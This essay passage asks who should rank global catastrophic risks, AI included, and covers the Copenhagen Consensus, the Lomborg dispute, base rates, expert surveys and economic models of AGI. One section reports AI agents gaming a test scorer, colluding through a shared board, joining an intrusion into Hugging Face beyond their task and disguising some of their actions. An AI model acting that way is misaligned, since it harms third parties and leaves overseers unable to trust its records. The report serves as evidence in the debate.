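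Economists can show how a discount rate changes a result. But market interest rates reflect how living people trade their own money now for money later, and people born in 2100 take no part in those markets. One of the weights in the ranking is how much to count harm to them, and here a panel of eight economists set it.

### Objections to the panel and its budget

The economist Jeffrey Sachs, then director of Columbia University's Earth Institute, published the best-known critique, *Seeking a global solution*, in *Nature* in 2004. Sachs objects first to the panel's membership. It had no natural scientists or public-health specialists, and most of its members were best known for work on other subjects. Lomborg replied that this was the point of the project, because economists, unlike climatologists and malaria experts, know how to set priorities between climate and disease.

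Lomborg's reply addresses who should do the ranking but not who should supply the facts. Sachs notes that economists also wrote nine of the ten background papers and almost all the commentaries. The Copenhagen Consensus was therefore less of a partnership between specialists and generalists than its design suggests. If a paper misjudged how a disease spreads or how a hospital works, few people present could have caught the error.

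Basic health services may be an example. The panel ranked HIV/AIDS control first and malaria control fourth, but put basic health services 13th. Yet the paper on communicable diseases, by the health economist Anne Mills, had warned that both disease programmes would need stronger health services to succeed. Sachs suspects that the panel, inexperienced in health, thought those services harder to improve than they are. The Economist, whose correspondent sat in on the private discussions, says the panel deliberately preferred proposals that demanded little of governments, so that less could go wrong. That rule is sensible for separate projects but works badly when a highly ranked project depends on one further down the list.

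Sachs also thinks the budget was too small. Spread over five years, $50 billion came to $10 billion a year, about 0.03% of the rich countries' annual income. Those countries had already endorsed an aid target that would have added $140 billion a year, 14 times as much. He argues that a small budget favours small, cheap schemes over large ones. Lomborg answered that $50 billion was realistic given how rarely donors keep their promises, and that the list would show where to spend first whatever the sum.

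The objection is stronger for health than for climate. A larger budget would have reached further down the list, and basic health services would have been worth funding, with an estimated benefit-cost ratio of between 2.5 and 5.8. No budget would justify a carbon tax that returns 30 cents on the dollar. Anyone defending the climate proposals has to dispute the discount rate or the damage estimates.

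Michael Grubb, an economist who has written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, disputed the assumption that there was a single budget. He told a House of Lords committee that no government planned to take the cost of emissions trading out of its foreign aid. The same is true of much of AI policy. If a law requires AI companies to test their models, shareholders and customers pay most of the cost, with money that would not otherwise have bought bednets. The budget argument applies fully only where one funder is choosing between such uses of its money, as a foundation or a research council might.

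### How the organisers framed the options

All three climate proposals required steep cuts in emissions soon. In a commentary, Robert Mendelsohn of Yale University suggested starting with a carbon tax of about $2 a tonne, far below the $150 in Cline's optimal plan, and raising it later. The panel preferred his proposal but did not rank it because nobody had presented it in detail. Sachs writes that with more time, the headline might have been that the panel supports a carbon tax.

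Thomas Schelling, one of the eight panellists, later made a similar point. He thought it was misleading to present climate change as the lowest priority, and he would have ranked a more modest climate proposal higher. Mendelsohn worried that the climate proposals chosen were bound to rank poorly.

The panel's defence is that it "ranked solutions, not problems", as the Minneapolis Fed's *Ranking the Opportunities* puts it. For example, the panel agreed that civil wars do enormous damage, but it doubted that the proposed measures would prevent them and ranked none of those measures. By this reasoning, placing three expensive climate policies at the bottom of the list is a judgement on those policies and implies nothing about how serious global warming is. The defence is sound, but it also limits the list's authority. A panel with the final say over the options it is given can still miss the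 best one if it isn't among them, and whoever writes the options influences the decision in a way that the final ranking doesn't show.

Some critics suspected that the exercise was rigged, not just poorly framed. Lomborg was a well-known opponent of the Kyoto Protocol, and the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that the panellists he chose tended to share his views. The Economist rejected the charge of rigging because of what its correspondent had seen, and noted that Cline, whom the organisers had picked to write the climate paper, favoured even stronger measures than Kyoto. But the magazine had co-sponsored the event, so it was not a neutral witness. Even if nobody instructs a panel, its conclusion can be predictable when the organiser knows its members' views beforehand.

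The Economist reports that a youth forum heard the same presentations and ranked climate ninth of the ten problems, so the panel's low ranking was not simply due to elderly economists neglecting the future. The forum's ranking is weaker evidence that the panel was right, because both groups heard the same three climate proposals.

The project also had little time. Sachs contrasts its five days in Copenhagen with the two years that more than 100 scientists, economists and officials spent on a World Health Organization study of health in poor countries, which he chaired. Stokey agrees that more work would have improved the figures. She expects it would have changed the ranking somewhat, but not reversed the largest gaps between proposals. The project revised its ranking when circumstances changed. According to Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently*, HIV/AIDS prevention fell from the top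 in the second round, four years later, because of progress in the meantime, while the bottom of the list stayed much the same.

### What the method would do with AI

The Copenhagen Consensus rankings of 2004, 2008 and 2012 contain no measure against AI risk, and neither Lomborg nor his centre appears to have published a ranking that includes one. The 2004 round still gives some idea of how AI proposals might fare.

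Discounting would lower their value less than it lowered the value of the carbon taxes. At 5% a year, a benefit that arrives in ten years keeps 61% of its value, while one that arrives in a century keeps less than 1%. If the danger of an AI catastrophe falls within the next decade or two, as Hubinger's estimate implies, the discount rate will not determine the outcome.

Missing evidence would hurt them more. The panel left 21 of the 38 proposals unranked, mostly because it had too little information, including a plan by the economist Barry Eichengreen to make financial crises less likely. Stokey thought the plan might bring enormous gains at negligible cost or achieve nothing, and most panellists felt unable to judge a new idea with no track record. Research on keeping control of advanced AI is in a similar position, and a panel that followed the 2004 rules would probably leave it unranked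 too. Refusing to guess therefore counts against every new danger, because an unranked proposal gets no money.

### The quarrel over Lomborg

Lomborg was a controversial generalist before the panel met. He trained as a political scientist and wrote his doctorate on game theory. In 1997 he read an interview with the American economist Julian Simon, who claimed that the environment was getting healthier, and set up a study group with some of his best students to prove Simon wrong. According to *Situating Bjørn Lomborg in the History of Climate Politics* (Olsen and Andersen, 2025), the group found to Lomborg's surprise that the data mostly supported Simon. This work led to a Danish book, which Lomborg expanded into *The Skeptical Environmentalist* in 2001.

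Simon became famous partly through a bet. In 1980 he wagered on the future price of five metals against the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had warned of overpopulation and scarcity, and he won. Economists study prices, so Simon was the specialist on this question and Ehrlich was the outsider. The story therefore supports the case for generalists less than it seems to, although people who favour generalists like it.

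Lomborg's book sold very well and infuriated many scientists. Leading journals published rebuttals, and the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson accused him of wilful ignorance. Critics pointed out that he had no training in environmental science and had published no relevant research in scientific journals. Environmental scientists complained to the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty, which ruled in January 2003 that the book was, objectively speaking, scientifically dishonest, though they did not find that Lomborg had misled readers deliberately or through gross negligence. In December the science ministry annulled the ruling, in part because the committees had not documented the errors they alleged. The committees decided in 2004 not to reopen the case.

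The annulment cleared Lomborg of the official charge because the committees had failed to list the errors they alleged. It was not a finding that his account of the environment was correct. Readers who want to know that have to check his individual claims. His lack of training is a reason to check them carefully, but it doesn't show whether they are true.

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, used the Lomborg affair as a case study in *When Scientists Politicize Science* (2004). He argued that scientists had turned a political fight over environmental policy into a fight over science, and that they would do more good by helping to widen the range of policy options. His diagnosis fits the Copenhagen panel rather well. Proposing a cheaper carbon tax might have done more to settle the disagreement than arguing further about whether Lomborg could be trusted.

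Olsen and Andersen take a harsher view. They think Lomborg's reliance on economic analysis reflects a deep scepticism about democracy, since it treats experts' calculations as decisive in public policy. They also report that in 2001 a new Danish prime minister who wanted to cut back environmental policy made him head of a government institute, which hosted the 2004 panel. This doesn't show that the ranking was wrong, but it does mean that a generalist, like a specialist, can gain authority by being useful to someone in power.

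### Economists and natural scientists on climate damage

The dispute surrounding the 2004 panel was an old one. In 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences published *Changing Climate*, a report in which economists and natural scientists wrote separate sections. The natural scientists expected global warming to have serious physical and biological effects. According to Olsen and Andersen, the economists either saw no problem in the build-up of carbon dioxide or advised waiting to see what happened. The contributors included Schelling and William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change.

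In 1994, Nordhaus published *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change*, a survey of 19 experts from economics, other social sciences, the natural sciences and engineering. He asked them how much various degrees of warming would cost the world economy. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists.

That gap has two possible explanations, with opposite conclusions about who should decide. The natural scientists may have known about physical effects that the economists left out, or they may have underestimated how well farmers and businesses adapt, which economists study. Estimating economic damage requires both kinds of knowledge, so the question fell partly outside each group's field.

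Economists' estimates have since risen. In Nordhaus's model, 3°C of warming costs about 2% of world output in the 2016 version and about 3% in the 2023 version, and some other economists' estimates are much higher. Critics had long complained that the model neglected tipping points, at which a gradual change in the climate sets off an abrupt one. Olsen and Andersen report that Nordhaus and others have acknowledged this gap and tried to fill it. So the economists have moved towards the natural scientists' view, partly for a reason that natural scientists gave them. Nobody can yet say which group's 1994 estimates were closer, because the world has not warmed by 3°C.

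The episode is a problem for the generalists' case. It is one of the few in which both groups gave numerical estimates of the same danger, and the later revisions suggest that the generalists, despite their broader method, had left out something the technical experts could see.

### Why specialists may overrate their own subject

Self-selection can distort a group's view even when every member is honest. Take 1,000 computer scientists, of whom 100 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and 900 put it at 1%. Their average is 2.9%. Now let half of the worried group choose a career in AI safety, along with 2% of the rest. The new field has 50 worried members and 18 unworried ones, and their average is 15%. A survey of AI safety researchers would report a risk five times as high as a survey of all 1,000, although nobody has exaggerated or changed their mind. (These numbers are invented.)

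The example shows that a survey of people who work on a danger may overstate how worried their profession is. It doesn't show which estimate is right, because the 100 may have had good reasons to worry. Selection can also favor people who are less worried. People who think AI is safe may be more willing to build it, and a writer who has made a career of debunking alarms is unlikely to have started out alarmed. The Delphi panel's low severity rating for overreliance also suggests that specialists do not always exaggerate the importance of their own subject.

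A separate charge is that talk of AI doom serves the AI industry's interests. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the British science writer Philip Ball describes AI doom as a story that the industry itself has imposed. The idea is that if a company's product might end the world, it must be very powerful. The economist and journalist Tim Harford writes in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that "AI merchants" have captured people's attention and distracted them from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and financial crises.

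The companies' mixed interests weaken this argument. Alarm may impress investors, but it also invites regulation and can frighten customers. And not everyone who sounds the alarm profits from it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023, citing his age but also warning about the technology. In a recent BBC interview that Harford cites, Hinton called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

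Generalists have interests too. Lomborg's centre has depended mainly on private donations since the Danish government withdrew its funding in 2012. If a financial interest in the conclusion disqualifies an AI company's researcher, it ought to count against a think tank as well. In both cases, it is a reason to ask for evidence that someone without the interest can check.

### What failed predictions of catastrophe are worth

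The Breakthrough Journal's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* begins with the American preacher William Miller's followers, who climbed hilltops on 22 October 1844 to await the return of Christ. It then turns to failed forecasts from the 1970s, including widespread famine and city dwellers in gas masks. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the dangers that people have expected to destroy civilisation, and presents AI as the latest.

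Palladium's argument is mainly about where fears of technological apocalypse come from. It finds no popular fear of this kind in the early Industrial Revolution, and hardly any in the age of railways and electric light, when technology was already changing daily life. The closest match was a worry about coal running out, which was common among intellectuals but barely reached the public. Palladium infers from this history that such fears spread for social reasons, regardless of how plausible they are. If the inference is right, the number of people who fear AI is poor evidence of danger, but as Palladium accepts, the reasoning behind each prediction should still be assessed separately.

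A rule of probability from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much a record of failed predictions should lower the estimate for AI. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next prediction comes true is 1 ÷ (n + 2). Counting Palladium's four earlier fears as failures gives one in six, or about 17%. With 20 failures the chance is about 5%, and with 98 it is 1%. The rule gives the first prediction an even chance, which favors people who predict disaster, and it treats all predictions as alike. Even so, it takes a great many failures to bring the figure far below Hubinger's 10%, and the result depends heavily on which predictions someone chooses to count.

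Some of the supposedly failed predictions could still prove correct. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year for 80 years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. The absence of nuclear war over that period is compatible with a risk that most people would find intolerable. Nobody would be alive to record that a prediction of human extinction had come true, so every such prediction on record must be either false or still open.

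The record is better evidence against narrow predictions with dates, such as a famine within a decade, because those have clearly failed. It is also a reason to ask people who predict an AI catastrophe what they expect to see beforehand.

### Sceptics apply the argument to AI

Harford complains about distraction, but the forecasts he reports do not show that AI gets more attention than its share of the danger warrants. They come from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that uses AI systems as forecasters. These systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. "Less than 5%" could mean anything from almost nothing to more than half of that total, so the forecasts are consistent with AI being the largest single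 risk.

Some technical specialists would discard such numbers altogether. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction from AI do not come from any validated model or method. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a bare number is not a reason. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a forecasting panel. Their argument removes one reason for deferring to technical specialists, the ability to measure the risk. Like Vermeer's objection to extinction forecasts, it applies equally to an economist's figure.

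*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, makes the generalists' case most openly. Its two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI, computer science or software engineering. They offer instead long experience of separating real environmental dangers from exaggerated ones. They have learned from it to examine each step on the way to a supposed catastrophe, and to expect new risks to resemble old ones and useful remedies to be fairly ordinary.

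They put that experience to good use on a RAND study of how AI might cause human extinction. By their account, RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, but thought an AI might secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gases to kill everyone. They ask why an AI that could take over factories to heat the planet could not also make more warheads. This excellent question requires no knowledge of machine learning. They also object to using extinction as the test. A ranking based only on extinction would omit a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions, which they consider unthinkable even if the species survived.

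The essay is less convincing where its argument depends on facts about AI. It calls the concept of misalignment incoherent because people apply it both to a model that obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks the rules to solve a problem. Many AI risk specialists would call the first case misuse, not misalignment. The essay also raises hard questions about whose intentions an AI system should follow, but its example confuses two risks that specialists routinely separate.

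The writers also claim that every prominent incident, including the July 2026 intrusion by AI agents into the company Hugging Face, involved models in settings designed to test their limits, much as test flights push a prototype aircraft to extremes. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. How reassuring this is depends on how closely the test models resemble the commercial ones, and on whether the safeguards would hold against a more capable system. Experience with environmental controversies is little help with either question. The comparison with test flights is also less reassuring when a test harms outsiders.

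## The case for deferring to technical specialists

The Breakthrough Journal essay was weakest where its argument depended on facts about AI. People who would defer to technical specialists expect this weakness from any outsider who ranks AI risks. A badly wrong probability spoils a ranking even if the ranker handles everything else carefully. They complain that generalists cannot check the mechanisms behind the probability, use economic models that leave out the case in dispute, have an outdated picture of AI, and merge risks that have little in common.

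### Mechanisms that outsiders cannot check

The chance of an AI catastrophe depends partly on whether AI systems will break their instructions to reach a goal, and whether their developers would notice in time. Accident records from older technologies provide little evidence on either question. Specialists can at least run experiments and examine what a system did.

They now point to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a string of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible,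 which the test's designers had not intended.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and one of them used it to set up a message board. Within a week, about 1,200 agents found the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. They quickly worked out how to produce the proof without doing the tasks, but they assumed that the automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject any proof obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had apparently never built that check, but hundreds of agents looked for ways to defeat it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that METR thinks was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

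The agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Some ran experiments that risked their own passing scores but gave the others useful information. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained actions that the agents had successfully disguised, all on a small scale.

This incident is good evidence for some of the steps in a larger catastrophe. Agents went beyond their instructions to get a score, cooperated when their developer thought they couldn't, and tampered with the records that people would use to catch them. The incident does not show that AI agents would take the later steps of trying to keep themselves running or seize resources, let alone that they would succeed against people trying to stop them. These agents were already taking a hacking test and were trying to get a passing score, and the attack wound down after many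 of their runs ended on 12 July.

How far the incident should raise someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how much more likely it was in a world heading for catastrophe than in a world that will be fine. To use invented ratios, if it was three times as likely, someone who had put the chance at 1% should move to about 3%, and someone at 10% should move to 25%. If it was only 1.2 times as likely, because capable agents cheat on impossible tests in either world, they should move to 1.2% and about 12%. Technical specialists have an advantage in judging that ratio because they know how agents usually behave on tests like this.

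Generalists can reply that most technical specialists couldn't have checked either. METR's researchers had access because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. There were so many records that the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation would require the ability to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. A professor of machine learning has none of that access. The objection therefore favours the small minority of technical specialists who have access to the companies, and generalists such as economists can use their findings once they are published.

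### Cowen, Alexander and the choice of base rate

In 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asked people who fear an AI catastrophe to make their case in formal models and publish them. This is a reasonable request from an outsider, because anyone who writes a formal model has to state every assumption, and readers can then challenge those assumptions without having built an AI system.

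Publication is not an entirely neutral test of claims about AI risk. In a comment on the essay *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, a reader who identifies as an economist says that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and that getting papers on transformative AI into journals is "a nightmare". That is one person's experience, but it suggests that a shortage of published models is weak evidence against the danger. The essay argues that the hard part of economic modelling is deciding which few features of the world to keep. The mathematics that follows is usually correct. A published model of AI catastrophe could therefore have flawless equations and still be no guide to the risk, if it kept the wrong features.

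Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He criticizes another argument Cowen made that year, and doesn't address the demand for models. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and concluded that we should go ahead. Alexander thinks this confuses not knowing what will happen with knowing that it will be fine. He says that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what would happen.

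Alexander then considers whether a base rate could support Cowen's conclusion. Someone might say that people have made a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming and none has killed everyone, so the rate is about zero. Alexander answers that about a dozen times a species in the human family has given rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the new species wiped out its predecessor, so the rate is about 100%. He oversimplifies the prehistory, since some of these species coexisted for a very long time. His point is that anyone who uses a base rate has to explain why AI belongs with the inventions or with the species.

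Alexander's own rule for ignorance, that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, is no better. A person who knows nothing about AI could divide the future into two outcomes, extinction and survival, or into three by splitting survival into good and bad. Extinction gets a probability of a half in the first case and a third in the second. Alexander makes the same criticism of people who count scenarios to show that each one is unlikely. He does not get his own estimate of 33% from the rule, though.

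He also doesn't answer one of Cowen's better points, which is that people grow gloomier the longer they argue about the future, because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments a society makes to cope. If Cowen is right, long study of AI risk could raise specialists' estimates even when they learn nothing new.

Cowen and Alexander are both generalists, and they disagree mostly about how to reason under uncertainty, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Technical knowledge helps more with choosing between the two base rates. AI agents that organise an attack nobody asked for look less like a printing press than Cowen's comparison implies.

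### Economic models that treat AI as a tool

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that training in economics can make it harder to think about very advanced AI. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), he asks what would happen to the price of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a bundle of chips, software, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and inventing things.

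Two well-tested economic principles give opposite predictions about the price of AGI. When the population grows, the additional workers find new and productive things to do, so labour keeps its value, which implies that AGI should stay expensive. When demand for a manufactured product grows, firms build more factories and learn to make it for less, which implies that AGI should become cheap. Byrnes argues that the price never settles, because manufacturers profit by making more AGI whenever it is expensive, and entrepreneurs profit by finding more work for it whenever it is cheap. Supply and demand therefore both keep rising, and he concludes that the economy would grow by much more than 100% a year. This contradicts a third principle that economists are sure of, that economies don't grow that fast.

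Byrnes's later essay, *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, matters more for ranking catastrophes. He complains that economists class AGI as capital, like an injection-moulding machine, and so never ask what it would be trying to do. Economics courses also teach, correctly, that trade is better than isolation, but robbing someone can be more profitable than trading with them. A model that treats AI as equipment people own cannot represent an AI that takes what it wants. In that model, the chance of losing control is zero by assumption, which is not evidence that the real chance is small.

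Byrnes accuses the economist Daron Acemoglu of a similar omission. Acemoglu forecast AI's effects over ten years and assumed, without saying so, that nobody would invent anything far beyond today's language models in that time. Byrnes doesn't object to the assumption itself, but he wants it stated at the front of the paper because many AI specialists dispute it.

A commenter on that essay replies that economists have no blind spot and just expect weaker AI than Byrnes does. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey counts against this defence, because economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year even when they had to assume rapid AI progress. But the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% was also far below 100%, so Byrnes disagrees with most of the technical specialists about growth too.

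Some economists do model the case Byrnes accuses them of ignoring. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, growth comes to depend on the expansion of computing power, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. A worker's wage approaches what the computing power needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere. Wages therefore depend on how scarce computing power remains, and Byrnes's first two principles imply opposite answers to roughly that question.

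Byrnes cites Maxwell Tabarrok's writing as an example of the one-sided view that labour always keeps its value. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) defends that view against critics who say AI will replace workers as engines replaced horses. He argues that engines beat horses by about the same margin at every job, so horses had nothing left to specialise in. AI might equal 1,000 human programmers but only two human economists, and people could then move to the work where its lead is smallest. Tabarrok would worry if AI's intelligence stagnated while robotics advanced rapidly, because robots with human-like intelligence would have a more even lead across tasks, leaving people less to specialise in. Byrnes includes robots in his definition of AGI, so they disagree more about which machines will exist than about the economics.

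Tabarrok also assumes that humans will own the AIs and spend the proceeds. This premise is sensible for forecasting wages, but it is no use for ranking the risk that people lose control of AI, because it already rules out that outcome.

Not all economists overlook this limit. In *The economics of transformative AI*, a talk on growth and jobs, Anton Korinek mentions the risk that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals, but says he doesn't have very much to say about it. In a March speech (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh discussed eight major assumptions of economic analysis that AI may reshape. Byrnes's objection is a good reason to reject a growth model as evidence about catastrophe, but not to ignore an economist who knows what the model leaves out.

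### How quickly a picture of AI goes out of date

A foreign-policy expert can go several years without updating their basic picture of how deterrence works. A basic picture of AI goes out of date much sooner. Andon Labs runs a contest in which AI agents manage competing vending-machine businesses. In early rounds, agents tended to help when asked. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 won a round in which it gave scammers' contact details to a rival that had asked for good suppliers, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in the comments on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier rounds that AI agents are too helpful would have had to reconsider.

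The Hugging Face intrusion made a ranking outdated even faster. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues closed their survey of security practitioners after the attack had ended but before it became public, so the respondents estimated the chance of AI operating outside human control without knowing about the most relevant event of the year.

Technical specialists outside the companies involved did not know about it either. Their views can also change a lot in a short time. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In a survey a year later, the date was 2047.

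Generalists can add that this fault is the easiest of the four to fix. An organizer can brief a panel on the latest systems the week before it meets, much as the Copenhagen Consensus commissioned papers for its economists. Some parts of a ranking, such as the value of a life saved, don't change when a company releases a new model. But specialists would have to supply the briefing, so a panel that depends on it is already deferring to them on the facts.

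### One line for several risks

Global risk rankings sometimes give AI a single entry, such as "adverse outcomes of AI", which covers both agents that escape control and quite different risks. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), by an Oxford economist, considers an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in very few hands and breaks democratic institutions. This could happen because the machines do exactly what their owners say.

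The two dangers can call for opposite remedies. Suppose the chance of losing control of AI is 1% and the chance of a small group using it to take power is 2%. A law then restricts advanced AI to two closely supervised companies. This halves the first risk to 0.5%, but the second rises to 3% because there are fewer rivals to hold the winners back. If the two risks don't overlap, the total has gone up from 3% to 3.5%. Someone with a single line for AI would probably have expected stricter control to lower it. (These figures are also invented.)

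Generalists answer that every broad ranking merges different risks. "Pandemics" includes natural outbreaks, laboratory escapes and deliberate attacks, which also need different remedies. A finance minister who wants to compare AI with disease has to start with broad categories, and even the 24 categories in the Delphi study combine very different events. Generalists also don't need an engineer to tell them to divide the AI entry. Carvalho, an economist, complains that fear of "malicious superintelligence and killer robots" has overshadowed the political and economic risks.

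Merging several AI risks into one entry works in a severity ranking, because their expected harms add up to a total that fairly summarizes the expected harm from AI. But the merged entry is useless in a cost-benefit ranking, because nobody can estimate what share of "adverse outcomes" a remedy removes without knowing which outcomes it affects.

### Which specialists?

Deferring to technical specialists is harder because they disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 10 to 20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and below 0.01% for LeCun. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are also computer scientists, reject putting any number on the risk of extinction.

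Even Hinton's view is hard to establish. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives his estimate as 50%, far above the figure on the other list. The difficulty arises partly because people use "doom" to mean human extinction, a permanent loss of human power, or either. A decision-maker who wanted to defer to Hinton would first have to find out which outcome he was estimating.

Surveying the whole field avoids having to choose which famous expert to defer to. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 1,321 of them gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered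 Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Of these researchers, 68% thought that good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists, about a third of everyone surveyed, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Evidently, many researchers are gravely concerned about AI while being generally hopeful about it.

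About 15% of the researchers invited took part. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about differences a survey team can observe, such as career stage, but among otherwise similar people, the worried ones may still have been more likely to answer.

Self-selection can greatly distort a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a Harvard event on the subject almost the same question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The two surveys were more than two years apart and differed slightly in wording, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who go to an evening event on AI and extinction tend to be worried already. The researchers' survey has much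 less of this problem, but it is three years old, and anyone who rejects generalists' rankings as out of date should have the same doubt about it.

### Why people who build AI disagree about it

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 study of disagreement about AI risk. One broad camp saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

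The unconcerned might worry if they read more, but people who find a subject unconvincing also tend not to study it, and Field's survey doesn't establish which came first. It does show that someone can be an expert in AI without having examined the arguments about its dangers, and many technical specialists are as much outsiders to those arguments as a well-read economist is.

Haggstrom (2026), in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, attributes most dismissal of the danger to denial, either that machines could ever surpass human intelligence or that such machines would want to harm us. He has good answers to both, but denial does little to explain the dispute among specialists. LeCun has spent his career trying to make machines intelligent and is unlikely to think that no machine could reproduce intelligence. It is also easier to explain why opponents are in denial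 than to show that they are wrong, a point Cowen's supporters could make against the other side.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* traces disagreements about AI risk to different assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard it will be to give AI systems the right goals, and how institutions will respond. Training in computer science helps with the first two questions but has little to do with the third. Two researchers could agree on every technical question and still disagree widely about the risk if only one of them trusted governments to act in time.

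### From building systems to predicting their effects

A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts gives reason to doubt AI researchers' reliability on questions that involve society. The group asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asked when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Respondents gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what would be possible. Researchers seem to have thought differently about the same machines when the question mentioned jobs.

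A decision-maker who defers to these researchers on automation has to choose between two answers almost seventy years apart. The gap doesn't show which date is wrong, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't help with the choice.

Some specialists separate the technical question from the social one themselves. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, one speaker expects AI capable of driving explosive economic growth in perhaps 10 to 15 years. But he is only 70 or 80% sure that such AI would push growth above 30% a year, so he expects that growth in about 20 years. His knowledge of AI supports the first estimate, but his remaining doubt is about how an economy responds to a new technology, which an economist is as qualified to judge as he is.

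Byrnes complains about economists, but he also says that people who work on language models tend to imagine that AGI will resemble the language models of 2025, just as military people imagine another weapon. The same habit could affect forecasts of catastrophe. An engineer who read the records of the July intrusion would be well placed to say whether the next generation of agents might try something similar. But the engineer's estimate of the risk also depends on whether OpenAI's competitors would slow down after such an incident, or whether a government would make them, and those are questions about companies and politics.

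## The case for dividing authority by type of question

Unlike that engineer, a political scientist might be able to predict how governments would respond to a worse intrusion, but could not predict what the agents might do. People who want to divide authority conclude that each discipline has authority over some components of a ranking, but none has authority over the whole ranking or over how the components should be weighted.

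An economist, a virologist or an AI researcher might claim with equal confidence that a dollar spent on AI safety does less good than a dollar spent on pandemic preparedness. To know whether this is true, they would need all five components for both programmes. They would also need to know what the next dollar would buy, which depends on what other funders have already paid for. A grant officer at a foundation may know that better than any professor.

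### Trespassing

The philosopher Ballantyne (2019) says in *Epistemic Trespassing* that experts trespass when they pass judgment in a field where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effect.

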